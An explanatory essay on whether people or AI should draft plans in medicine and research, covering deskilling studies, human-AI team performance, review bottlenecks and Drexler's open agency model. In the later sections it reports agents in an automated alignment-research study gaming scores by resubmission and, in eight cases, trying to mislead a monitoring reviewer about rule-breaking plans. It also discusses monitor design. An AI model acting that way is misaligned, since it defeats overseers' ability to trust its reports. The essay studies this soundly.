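In the trials that tested whether the person or the machine should answer first, every participant saw the machine's answer before giving a final one. A hospital also needs to know how well its staff would do if the software went down, and whether people who train with it learn to do the job alone.

Critiquing may well build this unaided skill, because the critic comments on something the person has just tried, while she still remembers why, much as a good teacher would. But a critic that reliably catches slips also gives her less reason to look for them, and people tend to get worse at things they stop practising. This deskilling would go further than the lapses in the prescribing and mammography experiments, which happened while people were relying on software, because it would remain after someone switched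 the critic off.

### Turning AIDA into a tutor

The Ohio State team adapted AIDA, its blood-bank critic, into the Transfusion Medicine Tutor to teach medical technology students. Like AIDA, the tutor commented as soon as a student marked an antibody incorrectly.

She could also press a button to see the program's interpretation of the current results, although her instructions were to try first. Miller and colleagues report that the program then put arrows only under the antibodies she had not marked correctly, so she did not have to read through what she already knew.

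The first trials were disappointing. Complete cases seemed to overwhelm many students, even though they had covered the subject in class. The designers added five lessons, four on parts of the task and one on complete cases. They also concluded that reacting to errors might not be the most efficient way to teach students who made so many, and they wrote a paper checklist of the steps an expert follows.

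They then randomly divided 30 students into two groups, which worked through the same lessons. One group had the immediate comments, the checklist and a human instructor to answer questions. The control group used the program with its tutoring turned off. These students got feedback only at the end of each exercise, when they saw a summary of where their answers differed from the correct ones and how an expert would have solved the problem, and they had no help relating it to each step.

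*The transfusion medicine tutor* (Obradovich and colleagues, 1996) reports that none of the 15 tutored students solved the case they attempted before the lessons. Afterwards, with the program's comments turned off, 87% solved a matching case and 93% solved another. The control group's success rate rose only from 7% to 27%. Both groups rated the software equally favourably, so asking students whether it had taught them anything would not have revealed the difference.

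The instructor may not have been essential. In a second study (Obradovich, 1996), 36 students used the tutor without an instructor and went from 19% correct to 83–86%. Their final scores were almost as good as those in the first study, but they improved less because they started higher. *Successful Use of an Expert System to Teach Diagnostic Reasoning* (Smith et al., 1998) reports their improvement as 64–66%, compared with 87–93% in the first study.

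### What the students had learned

The tutored students could keep their checklist during the test, so they still had some help. The table shows how many of the 15 students in each group made each error at least once, on the case before the lessons and on the matching case afterwards.

| Error | Tutored, before | Tutored, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not rule out antibodies that the results excluded | 13 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
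| Did not test the patient's own cells for the antigen | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Did not find enough reacting and non-reacting cells to confirm the answer | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Left a positive reaction unexplained | 14 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Wrongly ruled out a correct antibody | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

After the lessons, the groups differed significantly on the first four errors but not on the last, the wrong rule-out, where the gap between two students and four could easily be chance. The first four are failures to carry out a step, which a checklist is good at preventing. The immediate comments were best suited to correcting mistakes like the wrong rule-out. The checklist may therefore account for much of the difference between the groups. To find out, the team would have needed a third group with the checklist but no comments.

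Even so, most of these students could solve a hard case after the lessons, and almost none could before. The control group's poor results make it unlikely that practice alone explains the improvement. But the tests came right after the last lesson, so they don't show how much the students remembered by the time they worked in a hospital.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from experienced doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others.

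*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

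The software was a live detector, so its marks appeared while the doctor was still searching, before she had reached any conclusion it could critique. If it did weaken her skill, that would be better evidence against machines that share the search than against machines that check it afterwards. A closer test of critiquing would have her inspect a stretch of bowel and record what she found before the software showed her anything she had missed.

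The study was also observational: nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who pointed out that the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. This was largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

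Budzyń and colleagues' other figures give more reason for caution. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% rate before they had it. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. But a heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without the AI, whereas one might expect the software to make up for some lost skill.

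Most of the fall also came from a few people. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Groups that start unusually high often fall back without any change in ability. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the two centres with the highest starting rates, which also fell the most. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the additional growths doctors missed may mainly have been the less dangerous ones.

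The deskilling explanation holds up against some of these objections. The later patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should if anything have raised the rate. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. But in their published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two coauthors called the work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

### After the detector was removed

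A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors for longer, as they worked without a detector, then with one, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

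| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the detector. After the detector was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

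Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively on days without the AI, then recover once she knows it isn't coming back. That would be a problem for hospitals where the software sometimes fails, but not a permanent loss of skill.

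But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards could plausibly have been from 24% lower to 12% higher. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which might be the ones that less attentive doctors miss. The less experienced group had gained an average of 17 months of practice by the last phase. If they would normally have improved in that time, a lack of change could still mean some harm.

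A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre was even more encouraging. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas but did not change among the weaker ones. However, the research team included developers of the software, and the good doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

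### First drafts in Nairobi

Penda Health's AI Consult is much closer to a critic, because it comments on what a clinical officer has already written. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which its first response to at least one part of the visit was red. Over the 11-week rollout, this share fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the warnings and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not.

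The officers who saw the warnings therefore seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the program pointed them out. The improvement also appeared in the patient's history alone, which officers write first, so early warnings that improved the diagnosis later in the same visit can't fully explain it.

This is the best evidence that a critic can teach working clinicians, but the same language model supplied the lessons and marked the results. Officers could have learned which details in a note earned better marks, as the designers of telephone menus learned to avoid triggering their critic. They also knew that the model would read each draft, and that Penda was ranking them by the red warnings they left unresolved. The results don't show how officers would treat patients without the model.

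Penda could find out fairly cheaply by switching a random group of experienced users to shadow mode, which hides the warnings, for a month. Physicians could then compare that group's work with the work of officers who had never seen the warnings. If the experienced users still did better, they would have learned something that lasts at least a month.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Several experiments have given people an AI assistant and then tested them without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems. Some had an assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

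In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants mainly from the group without help. When they corrected this in a second experiment, with 585 people, the gap shrank, with the assistant group solving 71% and the other group 77%.

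How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had scored similarly on a pretest. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. They also skipped more of the final problems, and there was no penalty for skipping.

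*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that gives firmer evidence, because it randomly assigned the kind of help that about 1,000 high-school students received. An ordinary chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores, so even good practice scores were a poor guide to learning.

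Other experiments found the same gap between assisted and unaided work. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), help from an AI raised players' scores in a board game but gave them no reliable advantage when they played alone. Those who did best with help tended to do worse without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

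None of these assistants was a critic. The nearest test of one comes from *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). In it, 968 people wrote supportive messages to a language model that described realistic troubles, and some received personalized feedback on their messages. The feedback made people markedly better at expressing empathy, without making their messages more alike. Writing a supportive message is very different from identifying an antibody, but in both cases the learner makes an attempt and the machine comments on it.

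### What seems to protect skill

Attempting the task oneself is probably the best-supported protection against losing skill. The Transfusion Medicine Tutor and Kumar's experiment both included this step, and the people who did badly in Liu's experiment had mostly skipped it. Psychologists have long found that people often learn more from effortful practice, in which they retrieve an answer and correct their own mistakes, than from practice that goes smoothly. Fan cautions that researchers have randomly assigned the kind of help people receive but not how much thinking they do. A student asked for an attempt can simply guess, just as a hurried resident could click through ATTENDING's menus.

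Explanation probably matters too, but the tutor's control group received explanations at the end of every exercise and learned little. A comment seems more useful when the student can connect it with a particular step. Asking people to reflect is not always enough either. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, the odds that students revised their work were about three times as high after direct advice as after prompts to think about it, and combining the two worked best. Yet *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on learners' own thinking led them to ask an assistant for fewer complete answers and improved their later unaided scores. Direct advice may be necessary for novices but not for people who could find the mistake themselves if they had a reason to try.

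A third idea is fading, or withdrawing the help gradually as the person improves. A blood bank might have AIDA comment on every mark in a technologist's first month, only on her final answer in the second, and then on a random half of her cases. This is sensible teaching, but none of these experiments compared gradual withdrawal with constant help. People in Liu's study lost the assistant all at once, which may have made their later performance look worse than it would have after a gradual withdrawal.

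The most common proposal for hospitals is regular practice without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling this practice and tracking performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of the job once a machine does one part well, provided they can still cope when the machine fails.

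But the Polish doctors still practiced often without AI after the software arrived. They had it switched off for 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%), and detection in those examinations was lower than before the software arrived. If AI did cause the fall, this much practice without it did not prevent it. Practice may also need feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma without AI usually has no way of knowing, but a program that reviewed the recording afterwards could show her what she missed. She would still do the whole search herself, and the program would act as a batch critic.

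### The missing long-term tests

No study in this area has tested professionals without a true critic after they had used one for a year or more. The blood-bank experiments measured technologists' accuracy over a few cases, and the tutor's students took their tests at the end of the lessons. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling and found only the Polish study, which examined a detector rather than a critic.

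The lack of evidence on trainees matters even more, because they may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor could lose. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 review, combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It names how well these doctors perform without AI after training with it as the priority for future research.

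Fan points out that companies' records of millions of conversations with AI assistants show what people produced with help, not what they could do without it. Most experiments that test people without help do so within an hour of their using the assistant. In one exception that Fan cites, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

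A proper test of critiquing would measure people's unaided ability before they started, randomly assign them to work with or without the critic, and test everyone without it after several months and again after a year or two. The tests should include unfamiliar cases and faults the critic tends to miss, because those are where a hospital most needs its staff's own judgement.

It would also have to be large. Noticing a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22% takes roughly 800 colonoscopies in each group, even ignoring differences between doctors. A fall from 28% to 26% takes nearly 8,000 in each group to notice, so a single hospital could lose that much skill without the change being clear from its own figures.

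## Should people keep proposing when machines plan better?

The designers of early critics generally assumed that the expert knew more than the program. A program with partial knowledge could catch an anaesthetist's occasional mistake, and she supplied the knowledge it lacked. That assumption was already doubtful in the 1990s, when judges rated TraumAID's plans unacceptable less often than the care trauma patients had actually received. It no longer holds in much of diagnosis and in some research.

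If the machine's plan is better, a patient may do worse because her doctor drafted the plan. Miller claimed that critiquing had social and medicolegal advantages as well as medical ones, so his case doesn't fail entirely when the machine plans better. But keeping those advantages now means accepting less accurate plans.

### Doctors with a model, and the model alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

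The model's lead over doctors working without it was plausibly anywhere from 2 to 30 points, a wide range because the estimate came from three runs on six cases. Clinicians had also done a large part of the diagnosis by picking out the relevant facts and writing them up, and the researchers had refined the model's prompt. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor.

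Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The model did help in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a similar trial that asked 92 doctors open-ended questions about how to manage a patient.

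GPT-4 is now an old model, but doctors still don't make full use of newer ones. In *First, do NOHARM*, a 2025 study updated in 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. Transcripts showed that the physicians often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model they used, had suggested.

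If the physicians had added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the model. So the physicians' plans included something the model had missed. The scoring may also have understated the physicians' ability, because it often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. That probably favours a model that writes long lists.

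Machines also outperform people in some tests that require choosing what to investigate. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that works through a case step by step and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the system also chose diagnostic tests with lower estimated costs, although this was a simulation.

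Some experts still outperform machines. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports that a model beat less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists. In the same clinic, it might make sense for a consultant to propose and the machine to critique, but for a trainee this might make sense only as practice.

### Research ideas from people and machines

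In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents as researchers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten common faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, saw the scores on several benchmarks and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

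Twenty-eight human researchers also contributed ideas for seven of the faults. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from their results and the people could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. But in a second comparison, Chen and colleagues gave human ideas to agents, which could then improve or abandon them. On these problems, 30 runs that started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

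This applies to faults that people already know how to measure. Choices between research projects are harder to score, and in the TASTE benchmark even the best model's choices are barely better than chance.

### When a pair beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone.

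The result depended on which member was better. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

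They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can reject a bad identification, while someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for overruling the machine. If so, people are worst at using advice on the tasks where they most need it.

Pairing people with machines reduced performance in tasks that involved choosing from fixed options, but seemed to improve it slightly in tasks that involved creating something. The improvement could have been due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not. Writing a treatment plan is more like creating than choosing, which may be why the physicians' and GPT-5.4's combined plans would have done so well.

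In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then decided. The analysis is therefore better evidence about how people use advice than about critics that respond to a draft. Its experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, when AI was much weaker.

People may also have done badly because they had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had a condition in which people found out the right answers. Human–AI pairs tended to beat their better member when people got both those answers and the AI's explanations, but clearly did worse when people got only the explanations. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Many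 doctors also seldom find out whether they were right.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a doctor working alone makes the right diagnosis in 75% of cases, and a machine then critiques each one. The critiques spoil 5% of her right answers by talking her out of them. They catch 80% of her wrong answers, and she repairs 70% of those. The share she finally gets right is

h × (1 − k) + (1 − h) × c × r = 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.85

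Here h is her accuracy when she works alone, k is the share of her right answers that the critiques lead her to change to wrong ones, c is the share of her wrong answers that the critiques catch, and r is the share of those caught errors that she corrects.

The critic has raised the person's accuracy from 75% to 85%, but a machine that is right 92% of the time would do better alone. She still makes roughly 15 errors per 100 cases. In about four of these, she gave up a right answer. In five, the critic missed her mistake, and in six, it caught the mistake but she failed to fix it.

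Even if the critic caught every mistake, she would reach only 89%, because she would still repair just 70% of them. To match the machine's 92%, she would have to repair 83% of all her wrong answers, compared with 56% in the example. If the critiques never led her to change a right answer to a wrong one, repairing 68% would be enough. With the original critic, she would need to be right slightly more than 92% of the time on her own, which would make her at least as good as the machine. She and the original critic would also outperform the machine if its accuracy fell below 85%, as it might with unfamiliar cases.

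The example may overestimate how many errors the doctor would correct. In the hormone study by Huang and colleagues, junior specialists who answered before seeing the machine's suggestions corrected only 35–47% of their wrong diagnoses. At those rates, the doctor in the example would finish at 80–83%. But the hormone cases were unusually difficult, so the machine was often wrong too.

Reversing the roles, so that the machine proposes and the doctor reviews, doesn't guarantee a better result. If the machine is right in a share m of cases, and the doctor overturns a share a of its right answers and repairs a share b of its wrong ones, the result is

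m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b

| Arrangement | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 75% |
| Person proposes, machine critiques | 85% |
| Machine alone | 92% |
| Machine proposes, weak reviewer overturns 10% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones | 85% |
| Machine proposes, careful reviewer overturns 2% of right answers and repairs 50% of wrong ones | 94% |

The weak reviewer spoils about nine right answers for every two or three wrong ones she corrects. Review raises the score only if a, the share of right answers the reviewer overturns, is less than b × (1 − m) / m, where b is the share of errors she repairs and m is the share of answers the machine gets right. For a reviewer who repairs 56% of the machine's errors, the limit on a is just under 5% when the machine is right 92% of the time, but only about 1% when it is right 98% of the time. As the machine improves,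 its reviewer has to intervene more selectively.

These calculations treat every error as equally serious. A hospital might accept a slightly lower overall score from a reviewer who reliably stops the few errors that would kill someone.

### Does drafting keep people engaged?

Drafting a plan may help people notice a machine's mistakes, but in the trials that tested whether the person or the machine should answer first, this benefit was usually too small to raise overall accuracy.

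A better argument for a person's draft is that it can contain something the machine left out. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in models' recommendations. A doctor reading a sensible-looking plan has little to remind her of a missing blood test, but she can check the plan against her own list if she has already made one.

This is a reason to collect her ideas, but not to make her draft the starting point. She and the machine could write separate plans, and someone could then combine them. But if each draft takes her five minutes and she sees 24 patients a day, drafting takes two hours that she could spend seeing more patients or checking the most dangerous decisions.

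People can also benefit from a machine's help before they finish a plan. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help during the consultation listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of cases, up from 62% without it.

### Who chooses the goals and the options?

Whoever drafts a plan usually decides its goal. Suppose an 82-year-old woman's kidneys are failing, and she would rather have a shorter life at home than go to hospital for dialysis three times a week. A machine might produce a plan that includes the dialysis because that plan is the most likely to keep her alive. The plan would be wrong for her even if it were medically accurate.

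But she and her doctor can set the goal without drafting the treatment. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. The choice of benchmarks matters because when the agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

Fischer's group argued that people often discover their goals only by working on a design. This makes it risky to ask them for a full list of wishes and then leave the design to the machine. But the draft they work on doesn't have to be their own. A family can look at a machine's kitchen plan and realise that they want a table by the window.

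However, people who choose among a machine's plans may never think of a kitchen without fitted cabinets if every plan has them. Chen's agents also tended to propose similar methods, so a person choosing among them would have fewer distinct options than there were proposals. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, and 95% of those for power seeking relied on one family of techniques.

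Human proposals are not necessarily more varied or original. A language model rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues made novelty a condition of acceptance, the agents' novelty scores rose well above the people's. In a wider test, though, the more novel method did better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Asking a machine for different kinds of plan may therefore widen the options more easily than asking a person for one more.

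### Skill and responsibility

People who stop drafting plans may lose the ability to judge them, though the evidence for this is still limited. In the worked example, this matters even if the machine is usually right, because a reviewer whose skill has declined can lower the machine's score. But if doctors keep proposing plans to maintain their skills, and those plans determine treatment, today's patients are worse off, with about seven more wrong diagnoses per 100 in the example.

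A hospital could avoid most of this by separating doctors' practice at planning from patients' treatment. A doctor could draft plans for a tenth of her cases before seeing the machine's, and each patient would receive whichever plan looked better after a careful comparison. This would take more time but need not make treatment decisions less accurate.

A doctor can more easily answer for a plan she drafted, but people often answer for plans they did not write. A government minister is responsible for a policy that civil servants drafted, because she had the authority to reject it and the time to ask questions.

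Doctors may have the authority to decide on a plan but not enough time to review it. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, but argue that constant case-by-case oversight doesn't scale and is mentally unsustainable. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds to approve a plan, making her legally responsible for it protects the hospital more than the patient. She would understand the plan better if she drafted it herself, but she would also have to answer for the patients who did worse under her plan than they would have under the machine's.

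### Accepting every critique

A person can be the proposer in name while the machine makes the decisions. If a doctor accepts every change that a differential critic suggests, the patient gets the machine's plan, and the doctor's draft has only delayed it. An analytical critic leaves more of the doctor's work in place.

Rejecting critiques just to stay in charge would be worse. In the example, she could get 92% right by taking the machine's answer whenever it differed from hers, but to do better she has to know when to keep her own.

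People may accept more of a machine's output as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Death rates did not change, but they are a crude measure of how well radiologists read scans.

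The AI in that study flagged findings rather than critiquing a doctor's draft, but a hospital could examine critiques in the same way, by checking whether a doctor rejects bad ones more often than good ones. If she accepts both equally often, her approval adds nothing to the machine's answer, however much of the original plan she wrote.

### When people can't review fast enough

If machines write the plans, people have to review far more of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The measure of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that other engineers normally review before it goes in. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled and AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

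The company's total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment, which He and colleagues treat as substantive, fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%.

The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests each month as before, and reviewers mostly approved the extra ones without comment. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number without a substantive human review roughly quadrupled.

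The code did not obviously get worse, as the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but the reversal rate would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. The data also come from a single company with generous budgets for AI tools.

Keeping people as the proposers would prevent this bottleneck only by limiting the company to the code its engineers could write. Most companies will probably accept the extra output and automate more of the review. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) similarly predicts that AI will eventually both write and review academic papers. One author can produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle.

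### Drexler's open agency model

People can direct work without drafting the plans or reading every one. Eric Drexler calls one such arrangement an "open agency". People set a goal, and several AI systems propose different plans for reaching it. Independent critics compare the plans and help people choose. Other systems then carry out limited tasks within a budget and a schedule, while monitors report progress so that people can revise the plan.

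Drexler mentions travel planning as an everyday case. The traveller who has to be in the capital by ten could ask to arrive rested and spend no more than £80. One system might propose the early train, and another the evening train and a cheap hotel. A critic would flag that the second plan leaves £4 for dinner. She would choose, and a booking program would buy only that ticket.

This differs from the critiquing systems of the 1980s because the traveller doesn't have to write the plan, and from an expert system because she gets several plans with criticism of each. She doesn't need to know more than the machines. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, and that a single very capable model could fill any or all of them.

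His main concern is safety. An AI agent that plans and acts by itself could pursue the wrong goal through a plan that nobody else sees. If separate systems have to write plans down, criticise them and carry them out in small steps, people have more chances to catch an error. He accepts a single agent for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car, but thinks that building a factory or developing a drug calls for separate roles.

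Chen and colleagues' experiment used some of this structure. Agents proposed methods, one monitor checked their code against the rules, another compared the code with its written description, and a separate program scored the results. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The team reported none of the methods from these 39 attempts. But the agents and monitors were all versions of the same model, so they might have overlooked the same problems.

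Critics are more useful when their mistakes differ from the proposer's. Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's medical advice and found that mixing models from different companies worked better than using models from the same company. The gains also depended on a strong model doing the final review. A weak reviewer, whether a person or a model, can make a stronger model's answer worse.

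Separate roles may not be enough to keep people in control. A reader commenting on *the open agency model* objects that a system can drift towards bad results even if every part behaves well, as a company of decent people can. The reader adds that organisations often defend their goals too, so dividing the work doesn't guarantee that people can change its direction. Drexler would have to answer with details, such as who can stop a project and whether the monitors report to anyone outside it.

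Every part of the system may also miss the same fault. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems doing research on AI safety could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor machines detect. They are most concerned about tasks with no clear test of success. In those tasks, choosing between five well-argued plans may make people overconfident.

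### Matching the arrangement to the task

The best arrangement in each case depends on whether anyone can check the answer, whether a mistake can be undone, and whether people disagree about facts or about what they want.

| Task | Example | Who proposes | Who checks and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable and reversible | A code change with good tests | Machine | Tests and machine critics, with people examining a sample |
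| Checkable but irreversible | A dose of chemotherapy | Machine | A separate calculation, then a pharmacist before anyone gives the drug |
| Open-ended and mainly factual | A diagnosis that no test can settle | Person and machine, separately | A person compares the two, with help from critics |
| Value-laden and reversible | A kitchen plan on a screen | Machine, in several versions | The family, which can ask for changes |
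| Value-laden and irreversible | Surgery that might cost a singer her voice | The patient sets the goals, then doctor and machine suggest options | The patient, after hearing the case against each option |

A task counts as checkable only if the check covers what matters. Code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, and a chemotherapy dose can match the protocol when the patient should not be having chemotherapy. In both cases, someone has to ask a question the automatic check leaves out.

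How much review a plan should get depends on how easily it can be undone. If bad code changes take two minutes to undo, an engineer could reasonably let 100 such changes go through after automatic tests and use her afternoon to review the one that deletes customers' records. A fixed rule that a person must read every change would spread her attention evenly over all 101.

For open-ended factual questions, separate proposals make sense when the person knows something the machine doesn't. A family doctor may remember how a patient looked last year, which isn't in any record. If she has never met the patient and has the same notes as the machine, her proposal is less likely to add anything. An expert who still outperforms the machine, like the dermatologists in LaGrego's report, should keep proposing, with the machine as a critic.

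Many decisions also combine several kinds of task. For the woman with failing kidneys, whether to have dialysis depends on what she values. Predicting how she would fare with and without it is an open-ended medical question, while setting her drug doses is mostly a calculation. A machine could calculate the doses and draft the forecast, and her doctor could add what she knows about her patient's health. The woman would still choose whether to have dialysis.
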